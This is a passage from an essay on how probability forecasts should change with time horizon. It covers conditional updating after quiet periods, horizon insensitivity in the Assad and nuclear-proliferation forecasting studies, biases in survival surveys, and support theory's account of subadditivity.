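The same numbers would be less suspicious for a risk from AI if she thinks the most dangerous systems will arrive before 2030 and humanity will either lose control of them quickly or learn to manage them. The interviewer therefore needs to know what kind of risk she has in mind before deciding that a pattern is odd.

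### Going beyond the last horizon

Extending a forecast past the last date in a survey depends heavily on why the analyst assumes the rate is changing. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 1% for human extinction by 2100. The chance of extinction within a thousand years would be about 13% if their implied rate for 2051–2100 continued, but would stay at 1% if the danger ended in 2100. Their answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 give no reason to prefer either assumption.

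In a 2026 paper, Sepulveda-Jimenez applied a much more elaborate version of this comparison to the chance that civilisation collapses irrecoverably within a thousand years. The paper compares three structures for the hazard rate: one with a time of perils, one with several competing risks that move the world between states, and one in which the rate depends on how AI capabilities and governance develop. Sepulveda-Jimenez fitted the models to the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100. The median risk of collapse ranged from about 0.01 to about 0.49, and most of this spread came from the choice of structure rather than from uncertainty within each model.

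Those two results correspond to average rates of 0.001% and 0.067% a year over a thousand years. The lower figure is labelled "post-alignment", which presumably means it assumes that the problem of making AI systems pursue the right goals has already been solved. If so, part of the gap comes from that assumption, which the other estimate doesn't make, and the range exaggerates how much the shape alone matters. The forecasts did little to narrow the range. Extinction and unrecoverable collapse are different events, and once Sepulveda-Jimenez allowed for uncertainty about how they are related, the estimates stayed close to the model's starting assumptions.

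Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that any single figure for such a long period mostly reflects the modeller's choice of structure. A survey should therefore ask forecasters directly about any horizon that a decision depends on. The answers may still be poor, but they will be based on the forecasters' own assumptions about how the risk changes.

### When time passes and nothing happens

A forecast for a fixed date should also change as the date approaches. Suppose a forecaster gives F(T) for a horizon T, and by an earlier date t no catastrophe has happened. She can now discard the worlds in which it came before t. If she has learned nothing else, her revised forecast F′(T) is the conditional probability that she could have given at the start, which is the interval probability divided by the survival probability:

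F′(T) = [F(T) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)].

If someone forecast a 1% risk of catastrophe by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, and none has occurred by the end of 2030, they should then forecast 4.0% by 2050 and 9.1% by 2100.

The revision is larger for someone unsure of the rate. The forecaster who was unsure whether the rate was 5% or 0.05% a year began with a 52.1% chance of catastrophe within a hundred years. After ten quiet years, she should give 40.2% for the same end date. If she had been certain of a constant rate that also produced 52.1%, she would give 48.4%. Both forecasts fall because there are ten fewer years in which the catastrophe could happen, but the first falls further because the quiet years also make the high rate less likely.

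The formula never raises a forecast for a fixed date. If a forecaster goes from 5% to 8% for 2050 while no catastrophe occurs, she must have received bad news or changed her reasoning, and it makes sense to ask which. But a forecast for a fixed length of time, such as "the next twenty years", can rise without any news if the window now includes years she always expected to be more dangerous.

People often read too much into a quiet period. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord warns that when a forecaster names a single year, most people take it as the point after which they can start complaining that nothing has happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, considered 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance of this by then, and 50% by 2030. If 2028 passes without it and there is no other news, the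 formula lowers his forecast for 2030 to 32%. The quiet period is also only weak evidence against his judgement. A rival who had given 2% by 2028 would have assigned a 98% probability to what happened, compared with Kokotajlo's 73%.

### Do forecasters revise in this way?

Repeated surveys could show whether people follow the rule, but the available ones are about AI progress, where there has been far too much news to test this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on 264 experts and superforecasters who forecast, in mid-2025 and again nine months later, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They used a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

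AI did not reach those levels during the nine months, which should, without other news, have slightly lowered the chance of its reaching them by 2040. The averages rose, so recent progress presumably outweighed the lost time. We can't tell from the survey whether the forecasters allowed for the lost time, because we would need their original forecasts for the nine months as well as for 2040. The institute also asked about the arrival of artificial general intelligence in 2026, but it repeated only the question about AI's effect on society.

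Surveys of different people are even harder to interpret. Ord reports that AI researchers' timelines became about 30% shorter between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but those surveys didn't follow the same people. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that an average can move just because different people answered, so it tracks individuals. Kokotajlo and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, moved their forecasts later during 2025. In 2026, he and one of them moved theirs earlier again. The first change is in the direction the formula predicts when an event fails to arrive, but the reversal suggests that they were mostly responding to news. Their methods also changed. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines alongside improvements to its model.

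A cleaner test would be to ask the same people about at least two horizons, wait until the first had passed without the event, and then ask them again about the second and what they had learned in the meantime. The 2022 tournament could provide such a test after 2030, though the expected changes are small. For nuclear catastrophe, the superforecasters' medians were 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2100. One person holding both forecasts would need to lower the second to 3.5% if 2030 passed without a catastrophe. A single year of good or bad news about nuclear weapons could easily move the forecast by more than that half a percentage point.

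## How forecasters adjust for longer periods

Unless forecasters expect a danger to end soon, their probabilities should be noticeably higher for longer periods. Several studies suggest that people raise them too little. In the extreme case, called horizon insensitivity, someone gives nearly the same probability for a short period and a much longer one.

### The fall of Assad

The best-known example comes from the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe it in *Superforecasting* (2015). Suppose that in early 2012 someone asks whether Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria will fall within a given period. A forecaster might weigh its well-armed supporters and foreign allies against the defections from its army, find the arguments about equal, and say 50% without considering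 the length of the period. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman predicted that most forecasters would do this, much as people asked about protecting migratory birds had given similar answers whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds were at stake.

The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to a three-month or a six-month version of the question. The last two columns below are calculated from their answers.

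| | Within three months | Within six months | Six months at a constant rate | Implied chance in months four to six, if Assad survives the first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% | 10.6% |

Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted herself. But random assignment should have made the two groups of ordinary forecasters similar, and their answers together imply that the government was in great danger for the first three months and almost none for the next three. Someone who expected a decisive battle within weeks could believe that, but it's hard to see why it would have been the typical view. The superforecasters' answers imply a much smaller drop in risk, which ordinary uncertainty about the rate could explain.

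Assad stayed in power until December 2024, so horizon insensitivity helped the ordinary forecasters. Their 41% forecast for six months gets a Brier penalty of 0.17, while extending their three-month forecast at a constant rate would have given a penalty of 0.41. Tetlock and colleagues point out that errors can offset each other in this way. A forecaster whose short-term forecast is too high gets a smaller penalty if she then fails to raise it for the longer period, so good accuracy at a long horizon doesn't show that she understood the effect of time.

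The original study is probably *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a 2015 paper led by Barbara Mellers. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) credit the 2015 work with showing that superforecasters are better at adjusting their probabilities to the length of time, the region and the quantity in a question. The Assad figures are an unusually extreme example. On other questions, ordinary forecasters did adjust, but too little. Tetlock gave different periods, six and twelve months, in a 2015 class published by Edge, but the second is still twice the first, so the constant-rate figures are the same.

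It isn't clear why the superforecasters did better. They were the top 2% of participants each year, but they also worked in elite teams that shared more information and reviewed their mistakes more thoroughly than other teams did. Mellers and colleagues describe sensitivity to scope as a skill the superforecasters acquired, which gives some hope that training could improve it. But the groups differed in ability, motivation and teamwork, so comparing them can't show how much training alone would achieve.

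### When the yearly risk is known

Nobody knew the true risk to Assad, so we can't say exactly how much the probability should have risen. Laboratory studies avoid this uncertainty by stating the yearly risk and holding it constant, which leaves one right answer. If a drug has a 5% chance of causing a side effect each year, the chance of at least one side effect in five years is 22.6%. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) reports that only one or two people in a hundred solved a similar problem in an earlier study.

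They also summarise experiments from 1997 in which the psychologist J. K. Doyle asked about natural hazards and contraceptive failure over periods of up to fifty years. Among people asked for the chance of at least one occurrence, 16% in the natural hazard problems and 28% in the contraceptive problems did not see that this chance should rise steadily with time. Nobody used the correct method. The most popular method was to multiply the yearly risk by the number of years, which gives too high an answer and led some people to give chances above 100%.

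For rare catastrophes, repeating the yearly figure is a much more serious mistake than multiplying it by the number of years. At a risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in fifty years is 22%. Multiplying the yearly figure by fifty gives 25%, while repeating it gives 0.5%.

McCloy and colleagues tested whether different wording could help. In their first experiment, 37 people, mostly undergraduates, worked through problems such as one about a village where each person has a 30% chance of catching an eye infection each year. They had to say how many of 1,000 people would still have avoided it after one, two and three years. Half the participants got questions that directed their attention to the right group, such as how many of those who escaped infection in the first year would also escape it in the second. The right answers are 700, then 490 of the 700, then 343 of the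 490, so 657 people become infected at least once.

With this wording, participants got 22.0 of 24 numbers right on average, compared with 15.4 for those asked about all 1,000 people each year. Stating the risk as "30 out of every 100 people" instead of 30% made no reliable difference. The participants' rough work showed three main strategies.

| Strategy | People still uninfected after one, two and three years | Share of problems |
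|---|---|---|
| Apply the risk only to those still uninfected | 700, 490, 343 | 65% |
| Subtract the same number each year | 700, 400, 100 | 19% |
| Keep the number the same | 700, 700, 700 | 14% |

The last strategy shows complete horizon insensitivity. It was the least common of the three even though the participants had no special training, but they had to go through the years one at a time, which probably made the passing of time hard to ignore. In a second experiment, 58 students estimated how many people would suffer harm instead of how many would avoid it. Wording that directed students to the people not yet harmed helped again, with 25 of 31 using the correct strategy, compared with 13 of 27 without that wording.

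The helpful wording is a conditional question, like asking for the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 if none has happened by 2030. A survey could ask a forecaster to imagine 1,000 futures and say how many get through 2030 without a catastrophe, then how many of those also get through 2050. If she says 980 and then 950, her cumulative probabilities are 2% and 5%. This should reduce mistakes in combining the periods, but it may not make the forecasts more accurate, because McCloy's participants knew the yearly risk and a catastrophe forecaster has to estimate it.

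An average can also hide opposite mistakes. In *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019) studied how people judge the chance of at least one flood over a long period. One cluster of people severely underestimated the risk, and another moderately overestimated it. Those who underestimated it also took more risks when choosing insurance. Giving people the cumulative probability for the relevant period, instead of the yearly one, improved their judgements and choices. For a flood with a 1% chance each year, that means telling a homeowner with a thirty-year mortgage that the chance of at least one flood in that time is 26%.

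### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Experts may do better than students on subjects they know, but few studies have asked them about periods long enough to matter here. The main exception is a study by Tetlock and colleagues, which covered forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. It was a small part of a larger project, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged 21 possible nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Four participants in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine in 1997 counted as experts on borders and secession. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

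Tetlock and colleagues expected many forecasters to adjust too little for longer periods, because people find it natural to judge how strongly something tends towards an outcome. A forecaster may decide that a government is determined to build a bomb, and her impression is the same whether the question covers five years or twenty-five. She turns it into a probability for the first period, then anchors her estimates for later periods on that number.

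The following table combines experts and generalists. The share that happened counts each event once for every person who forecast it.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, average forecast | 6% | 10% | 17% |
| New nuclear powers, share that happened | 4% | 10% | 11% |
| Border changes and secessions, average forecast | 7% | 11% | 20% |
| Border changes and secessions, share that happened | 10% | 13% | 23% |

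Across both subjects, the average forecast rose by four percentage points between five and ten years and by eight between ten and twenty-five, so these forecasters weren't completely insensitive to the horizon. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the instructions said that cumulative risk can't fall and asked how slowly or rapidly it would rise. The Assad forecasters had to notice for themselves that the horizon mattered.

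To see how people adjusted, Tetlock and colleagues applied two simple rules to each five-year forecast and compared the results with the person's forecasts for later horizons. Compounding treats the risk as constant, while addition multiplies the five-year probability by the number of five-year periods, up to a limit of 100%. For someone who answered 20%, 50% and 80% for 5, 10 and 25 years, compounding gives 36% and 67% for the later horizons, which are off by 13.5 points on average. Addition gives 40% and 100%, which are off by 15. Across all the forecasts, the average error was 8 points for compounding and 10 for addition, a statistically clear difference.

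The forecasts seem to lie somewhere between no adjustment and full compounding. A third rule, not included in Tetlock and colleagues' comparison, is to repeat the five-year answer at every horizon. The average forecast was 4 points above the five-year answer at ten years and 12 points above it at twenty-five. If nobody's forecasts fell, the third rule would therefore miss by an average of 8 points, about the same as compounding, so the comparison does not show that the forecasters were compounding. Addition does worst because it predicts the largest rise.

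The most direct evidence that forecasters adjust too little is that most forecasts starting at 10% or more rose less than compounding predicts. But the scale's 10% steps probably exaggerate the shortfall. A forecaster who believes in a constant hazard rate of 1.3% a year has true probabilities of 6.3%, 12.2% and 27.7% at the three horizons, which she has to enter as 10%, 10% and 30%. Compounding from 10% predicts 19% and 41% at the later two, so she seems to adjust far too little although her beliefs are consistent. Rounding down has the opposite effect, so a forecaster who believes in 0.9% a year has to enter 0%, 10% and 20% and seems to adjust too much. Looking only at forecasts that start at 10% or more includes the first forecaster but excludes the second. Since most of the events were unlikely, many of the 10% answers may well have been rounded up.

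Tetlock and colleagues also argue that the more accurate forecasters handled time more logically. The proliferation experts were clearly more accurate than the generalists about new nuclear powers, with average Brier scores of 0.03 and 0.06, and among forecasts starting at 10% or more, theirs were closest to compounding. But across all the forecasts, expertise made no significant difference to the distance from compounding. The border experts had no advantage in accuracy. The link between accuracy and sensitivity to the horizon is plausible, and the Assad result also suggests it, but this study adds only a little support.

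### Whether a constant rate is the right standard

All these comparisons treat a constant yearly risk as correct. Tetlock and colleagues raise the objection that the forecasters may have been right to depart from compounding, because the yearly risk of a border change can rise or fall. They reply that this may be true of some periods of history, but that it was not true of 1997 to 2022.

This reply is unconvincing. Of the 40 possible border changes and secessions, four happened in the first five years, one in the next five and four in the following fifteen. At the rate of the first five years, 19% would have happened within ten years and 41% within twenty-five, but the actual figures were 12.5% and 22.5%. This slowdown doesn't prove that any particular border became safer, since the most unstable ones tend to change first. And with only nine events, the timing may be mostly chance. But the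 record gives no reason to think the risks were constant.

The reply also relies on hindsight. Even if the yearly risk turned out to be constant until 2022, a forecaster in 1997 could reasonably have expected it to change, or been unsure how high it was. Her forecasts would then have been coherent, even if they were wrong. To show that she made a *logical* error, the researchers would have needed to ask her a conditional question about the later years.

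A constant rate is still a useful benchmark, because a large departure from it needs an explanation. The ordinary forecasters' answers about Assad imply that the risk fell by about 97% after three months, which would need a very unusual explanation. The departures in the 1988 and 1997 forecasts are much smaller, and rounding, uncertainty and expected changes in the world could together explain many of them.

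### Nuclear war over a century

In 1997, the 34 participants in the same study estimated the probability that one or more nuclear weapons would be used in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table gives their average estimates and the annual hazard rates these imply for the period ending at each horizon.

| Horizon | Proliferation experts | Implied rate per year | Others | Implied rate per year |
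|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (2007) | 5% | 0.51% | 13% | 1.39% |
| 25 years (2022) | 11% | 0.43% | 18% | 0.39% |
| 50 years (2047) | 29% | 0.90% | 30% | 0.63% |
| 100 years (2097) | 40% | 0.34% | 42% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed mainly about the first ten years. Their forecasts for the century are almost the same. If no nuclear weapon had been used by 2007, the experts' averages imply a 37% chance that one would be used by 2097, compared with 33% for the other group's.

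At first sight, the experts also seem much better at adjusting for longer periods. If their ten-year rate had continued, the later probabilities would have been 12%, 23% and 40%, and they gave exactly 40% for the last period. For the others, the same calculation gives 29%, 50% and 75%, far above their actual answers of 18%, 30% and 42%.

However, this agreement is partly luck. The spread of the experts' ten-year answers suggests that about half of them said 0% and the rest said 10%. Once we allow for rounding, their average could have been between about 2.5% and 10%, which would put the constant-rate forecast for the century between 22% and 65%.

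A group's averages, like its medians, can fit a constant yearly risk that no member believes in. Suppose half of a group says 0% for both ten years and a century, and the other half says 10% for ten years and 80% for a century. The averages are 5% and 40%, which fit a constant risk of 0.51% a year. But the first half sees no risk, and the second half expects the risk to grow, since a constant 10% per decade would give only 65% over a century. The experts were less divided than this, but they still disagreed widely about the century, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points around their average of 40%.

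In both groups, the rate implied by the average answers rises after 2022. Disagreement among people who each believe in some constant rate can't produce that pattern, and neither can one person's uncertainty about a constant rate. So unless rounding pushed most of the answers in the same direction, at least some forecasters in each group gave answers that imply a more dangerous second quarter-century. They may have had a reason, such as the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. They may also have raised their answer by a step or two on the scale each time the horizon moved, without considering that the third period was ten years longer than the second.

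The longest forecasts also depended most on forecasters' general outlook. People who considered nuclear deterrence fragile gave higher probabilities of nuclear war, and the correlation grew from 0.55 at ten years to 0.77 at a hundred. Part of the increase may come from the scale, since short-range answers clustered at 0% and 10% leave little variation to explain. The increase would also make sense if forecasters had some specific evidence about the next decade but relied mostly on their general outlook for the rest of the century.

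Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the experts' lower forecasts for the first two horizons scored better, with an average Brier penalty of 0.01 compared with 0.06 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with a penalty of 0.85 compared with 0.73. A single quarter-century without nuclear war is therefore weak evidence of which group better estimated the yearly risk, and even weaker evidence of how either should have extended its estimate to 2097.

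## Errors in survival surveys, where the true rates are known

Forecasts of one's own death are much easier to check than forecasts of nuclear war. Surveys have asked tens of thousands of people to estimate their chance of living to a particular age, and some have asked each person about several ages. Life tables give the true hazard rates, meaning the average yearly death rates at each age, and researchers can later see which respondents died. This makes survival surveys the best large test of how people forecast over ten years or more.

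### Too low when young, too high when old

Much of the evidence comes from the Health and Retirement Study, which has interviewed Americans over 50 every two years since the 1990s. In *Cognition, Optimism, and the Formation of Age-Dependent Survival Beliefs*, Grevenbrock, Groneck and colleagues (2021) analysed 38,846 answers from people aged 65 to 89 about their chances of living another 11 to 15 years. A life table gives only the average for each age, so they used deaths in the survey to estimate each person's own chance from characteristics such as health. On average, people aged 70 or younger underestimated their chances and people aged 75 or older overestimated them. The 2018 discussion paper by Grevenbrock and colleagues estimates that 65-year-olds were too low by about 10 percentage points on average and 85-year-olds too high by about 15.

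Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, in *YOLO*, found a similar pattern over a wider range of ages. They asked nearly 5,000 Americans aged 28 to 78 to estimate their chance of living at least one, two, five or ten more years, with most respondents asked about only one of these horizons. Men aged 38 underestimated their chance of surviving one more year by more than ten percentage points. Men aged 68 were about right over short periods but overestimated their chance of surviving ten years by about five percentage points.

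For a 38-year-old, underestimating one-year survival by ten points implies a risk of death of at least 10%, roughly fifty times the true risk. Someone who believed in a 10% risk every year would put his chance of surviving ten years at 35%, which is more than 60 points too low. The largest underestimates that Heimer and colleagues describe are around ten points, so younger people evidently didn't extend their one-year risk to the longer periods. Part of the one-year error may be imprecision, because when the true chance of survival is above 99%, a careless answer can be far too low but not far too high.

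Heimer and colleagues think vivid causes of death also contribute to these errors. Respondents gave unnatural causes, such as violence, about half as much weight as illness or ageing, although these account for only about a twentieth of deaths. People who were more pessimistic about their own survival also gave higher estimates of deaths in plane crashes, but not of people struck by lightning. These are only correlations. Half the respondents were shown the official rates for someone of about their age and sex, but their answers were similar to everyone else's.

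### Mortality that rises with age

Grevenbrock and colleagues compared people of different ages over roughly the same length of time. To see how people adjust for a longer horizon, we need two answers from the same person. Elder (2007), in *Subjective Survival Probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study*, used answers from people who had estimated their chances of living to both 75 and 85. The yearly risk of death rises steeply with age. For American men in 1992, it was under 2% at 65 and over 12% at 85.

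If the yearly risk of death were constant, a 65-year-old's chance of surviving twenty years would be the square of her chance of surviving ten. A 70% chance of reaching 75 would imply a 49% chance of reaching 85, and rising mortality should make the chance of reaching 85 lower still. Of the 817 people aged 65, 46% gave an answer for 85 that was at least the square of their answer for 75, which implies a risk that stays flat or falls. On average, the answer for 85 was only four percentage points below the square, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

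Elder found that 50-year-olds who gave a 1% higher chance of living to 75 gave, on average, a 1.17% higher chance of living to 85. A constant death rate would make the second difference 1.40%, and the life table makes it 2.33%. Random errors in the answers lower the measured figure. When Elder corrected for them using the same people's answers in other interviews, the figures rose, but for people aged 60 and over they were still below what a constant death rate would give.

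People in their early fifties were too pessimistic about reaching 75, and people in their early sixties were too optimistic about reaching 85, although both were looking more than twenty years ahead. The length of the forecast therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem, and this pattern isn't quite the same as the horizon insensitivity of the ordinary forecasters who were asked about Assad. Many respondents lowered their answers for the later age, but not by enough to reflect the rising risk of death.

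Uncertainty about the rate does little to justify errors in survival surveys, though it can explain a falling hazard in a catastrophe forecast. A life table already averages over frail and robust people, so someone who knows only her age and sex should give the table's figures. People who know more about their health should give different answers, but their answers should still average to the table's figures at each age.

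Rounding is a better excuse for implausible answers. Suppose a 65-year-old believes she has a 70% chance of reaching 75 and a 27% chance of reaching 85. These beliefs imply a yearly risk of death that rises from 3.6% in the first decade to 9.5% in the second. If she rounds both answers to the nearest multiple of 50, she says 50% twice, which implies no chance of dying between 75 and 85.

*Individual Survival Curves Comparing Subjective and Observed Mortality Risks* (Bissonnette, Hurd and Michaud, 2014) uses a statistical model that allows for rounding, and finds that people's answers implied about the right increase in mortality with age. But it uses only one target age from each interview, so the model has to assume the shape of each person's survival curve. Elder's comparison of two answers from the same person is closer to a coherence check. *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Mortality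 Expectations* (Elder, 2013) also finds that life tables predicted deaths in the survey much more accurately than the respondents did. I think people do allow too little for rising mortality, but the 46% figure exaggerates how many do.

### How repeatable the answers are

A coherence check treats each answer as a fairly exact statement of belief. *Test-Retest Reliability of Subjective Survival Expectations* (de Bresser, 2016) tested this assumption with a Dutch panel whose members answered two surveys, usually within the same month. One survey used a scale from 0 to 100 and the other used 0 to 10. The table shows how often a person's two answers about surviving to the same age could reflect a single belief, given as a range across four target ages.

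| Assumption about rounding | Answers that agree |
|---|---|
| None: the answers must be identical | 16–22% |
| People answer as precisely as each scale allows | 24–37% |
| Each person rounds all answers in a survey to a similar degree | 32–46% |
| Each answer may be rounded as coarsely as possible | 61–77% |

Agreement was no better among people who reported the same health both times, so most of the differences were probably noise. But some were systematic. Men aged 65 to 73 gave themselves an average 40.9% chance of reaching 85 in the first survey and 52.5% in the second. The life table figure was 45.7%, so the same men looked pessimistic in the first survey and optimistic in the second. The scale may not be the only cause, because the second survey also asked about health, smoking and drinking before the survival question.

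Bissonnette and colleagues estimate that 33.7% of people in the American survey rounded to the nearest multiple of 50, 15.8% to a multiple of 25, 37.8% to a multiple of 10 and 11.0% to a multiple of 5. Only 1.7% gave precise answers. Ignoring the rounding makes people seem to disagree more than they do. Treating every answer as precise roughly doubled the model's estimate of the variation in people's underlying risk.

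An answer of 50% may not be an estimate. In 2006, 23% of respondents gave themselves a 50% chance of living to 75. When interviewers asked a follow-up question, only 37% of this group said they were equally likely to die before 75 as after it.

Despite all this noise, between 98% and 99% of the Dutch answers followed the basic rule that a later age must have the same or a lower chance of survival. Passing this check is therefore weak evidence that answers are precise. But in India, about a quarter of respondents broke the rule when asked about one, five and ten years, according to *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*.

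### "Live to" and "die by"

A 70% chance of living to 75 should mean a 30% chance of dying before then. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues asked some people for their chances of living to various ages and others for their chances of dying by those ages. Across three studies with 2,300 people, the "live to" answers implied a life expectancy 7.4 to 9.2 years longer than the "die by" answers did.

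One explanation is that each wording brings different reasons to mind. Someone asked about living to 85 may think of a healthy grandmother, while someone asked about dying by 85 may think of a father's heart attack. But the effect could also arise without any difference in belief. *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life* (Comerford and Robinson, 2017) gives the example of a person who thinks she has a 15% chance of being alive at some age and always gives answers five percentage points too high. She says 20% when asked about living and 90% when asked about dying, which implies only a 10% chance of living.

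Their own experiment reproduced the effect when people gave percentages, but the effect reversed when they named an age. The "die by" wording then gave a life expectancy about three years longer. In a second, representative British sample, people expected on average to die by 83.5 but to live to only 81.7. So the wording doesn't simply make people more or less optimistic.

The wording also affected coherence. Of the 220 people who answered in percentages, 28 gave themselves a better chance of being alive at an older age than at a younger one, and 24 of those 28 had answered the "die by" version. But the "live to" version had a different drawback, since 18 of the 21 people under 65 who were certain they would reach 65 had answered that version.

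### Beliefs or percentage scales?

Comerford (2021), in *Apparent age and gender differences in survival optimism*, argues that younger people look pessimistic about their survival and the very old look optimistic because of how people use percentages. If people avoid the ends of the scale, their answers will be too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. Surveys ask younger people about ages they will probably reach and the very old about ages they probably won't, so this habit would produce the pattern even if both groups' beliefs were equally accurate.

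The remedy is to compare people whose true chances of survival are the same. In England, a 69-year-old woman's chance of reaching 80 was almost identical to a 61-year-old man's chance of reaching 75, at 79.5%. Once Comerford allowed for the true chances, older people were no more optimistic than younger ones, and men no more than women. Adjusting the answers for the way people use the scale also improved predictions of who would die, but they were still weak.

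There is other evidence that people use the scale differently. In a survey of fourteen European countries and Israel, the share who were 100% certain of living another 11 to 15 years ranged from 4.8% in the Czech Republic to 24.8% in Ireland. The share was 24% in Denmark and 8.2% in Belgium, although Belgians lived about a year longer than Danes.

The scale probably isn't the whole explanation. Heimer and colleagues found the same pattern when they also asked people what age they expected to reach. Women aged 28 expected to live to 84, compared with an official projection of 86, while 78-year-olds expected to live longer than projected. Grevenbrock and colleagues found that people who did worse on cognitive tests underestimated their chances of survival by about five points more at 65, and overestimated them by about five points more at 85. That fits either explanation, since people who find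 probabilities difficult may be bad at both judging and reporting them.

### Applying this to catastrophes

How people use the scale matters even more for catastrophes, because the probabilities are close to zero. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 1% by the end of 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, but each of her answers lies a tenth of the way from her belief to 50%. The rates below are calculated from 1 January 2027.

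| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Rate per year to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she believes | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| What she answers | 5.9% | 9.5% | 14% | 1.5% | 0.20% | 0.10% |

The later rates hardly change, but the first is six times too high. Her answers now show a hazard rate that falls sharply after the first horizon, as if she had ignored the length of time. An interviewer who sees this pattern should check how the respondent uses small percentages before concluding that she neglected the horizon. The size of the distortion in this example is invented, and skilled forecasters may show much less of it. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) found that about half of the respondents in the American survey gave finer answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale.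 That should help with unlikely events, but many extinction forecasts require much finer distinctions than that between 2% and 5%.

The wording effect probably also applies to catastrophe forecasts, since it doesn't depend on knowing anything about ageing. Catastrophe surveys usually ask for the chance that the event happens by a date, which resembles "die by". Asking for the chance that humanity survives might reduce the number of forecasts that move the wrong way between horizons. But if people also round a high chance of survival up to 100%, this wording would produce more answers of zero risk. The usual wording seems better for the main forecast, and researchers could give the survival version to a random subgroup to measure how much the wording matters.

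The direction of the errors is less likely to carry over to catastrophe forecasts. Old people overestimate their chances of survival, but this doesn't show that forecasters underestimate the risk of extinction in the distant future. Survival surveys can be checked against life tables, which make it clear when people's answers change too little with the time horizon. No life table exists for extinction, so a catastrophe forecast that changes just as little may be reasonable.

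People also have far more evidence to draw on when they forecast their own survival. They know their health and how long their parents lived, and they have watched others grow old. Survival surveys could therefore overstate how well people forecast catastrophes. Even so, the answers don't always reflect familiar facts. At 65, American women were about nine percentage points more likely than men to reach 75 and sixteen points more likely to reach 85, yet Elder found that men and women gave nearly identical average answers.

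## When the parts of a risk add up to more than the whole

When survey respondents estimate a risk separately for each of the periods that make up a century, their probabilities usually add up to more than the probability they give for the whole century. This violation of the additivity rule, called subadditivity, can also occur when they estimate a risk separately for each cause.

### Support theory

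The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave the best-known explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A longer description of the same event can bring more evidence to mind. In one experiment, people gave a 58% probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. Others gave 18% for cancer, 22% for a heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

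In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. Her probability for A, when the only alternative is B, is A's share of the total:

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

If A covers two exclusive possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then according to Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*,

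s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The left-hand inequality means that listing the parts of an event can increase its support. For example, "Joe will fly to Miami this year" may seem less likely than "Joe will fly to Miami this year for business or for pleasure". The right-hand inequality, from a 1997 paper by Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky, means that judging the parts one at a time can increase the total support further.

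Suppose a forecaster sees 1 unit of support for a first catastrophe by 2030, 4 for 2031–2050, 5 for 2051–2100, and 90 for no catastrophe by 2100. Suppose also that possibilities lose a fifth of their support when a question lumps them together. The last column assumes that "no catastrophe" keeps all its support because it is such an obvious alternative.

| Question | No loss of support | Everything lumped together loses a fifth | Only lumped catastrophes lose a fifth |
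|---|---|---|---|
| First catastrophe by 2030 | 1% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| First catastrophe in 2031–2050 | 4% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| First catastrophe in 2051–2100 | 5% | 6.2% | 5.1% |
| Sum of the three periods | 10% | 12.4% | 10.1% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, asked directly | 10% | 8.2% | 8.2% |

In the last column, the forecasts for the separate periods are almost right and the forecast for the century is too low. Brenner and Koehler's version of the theory allows for this, because each alternative can lose a different amount of support. So when the period forecasts sum to more than the forecast for the century, an analyst shouldn't assume that the period forecasts are wrong.

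Stronger evidence can make the excess larger. Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier study in which people estimated the probability that each of five murder suspects was guilty. The estimates had a higher sum when the case description gave stronger evidence against every suspect. A survey that introduces each period with a vivid scenario would probably inflate the sum in the same way. *Support Theory* also reports that subadditivity is weaker when people estimate frequencies, which is another reason to ask forecasters to imagine 1,000 futures.

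### Survival divided into four periods

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on periods of time. They asked 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of only one of four outcomes.

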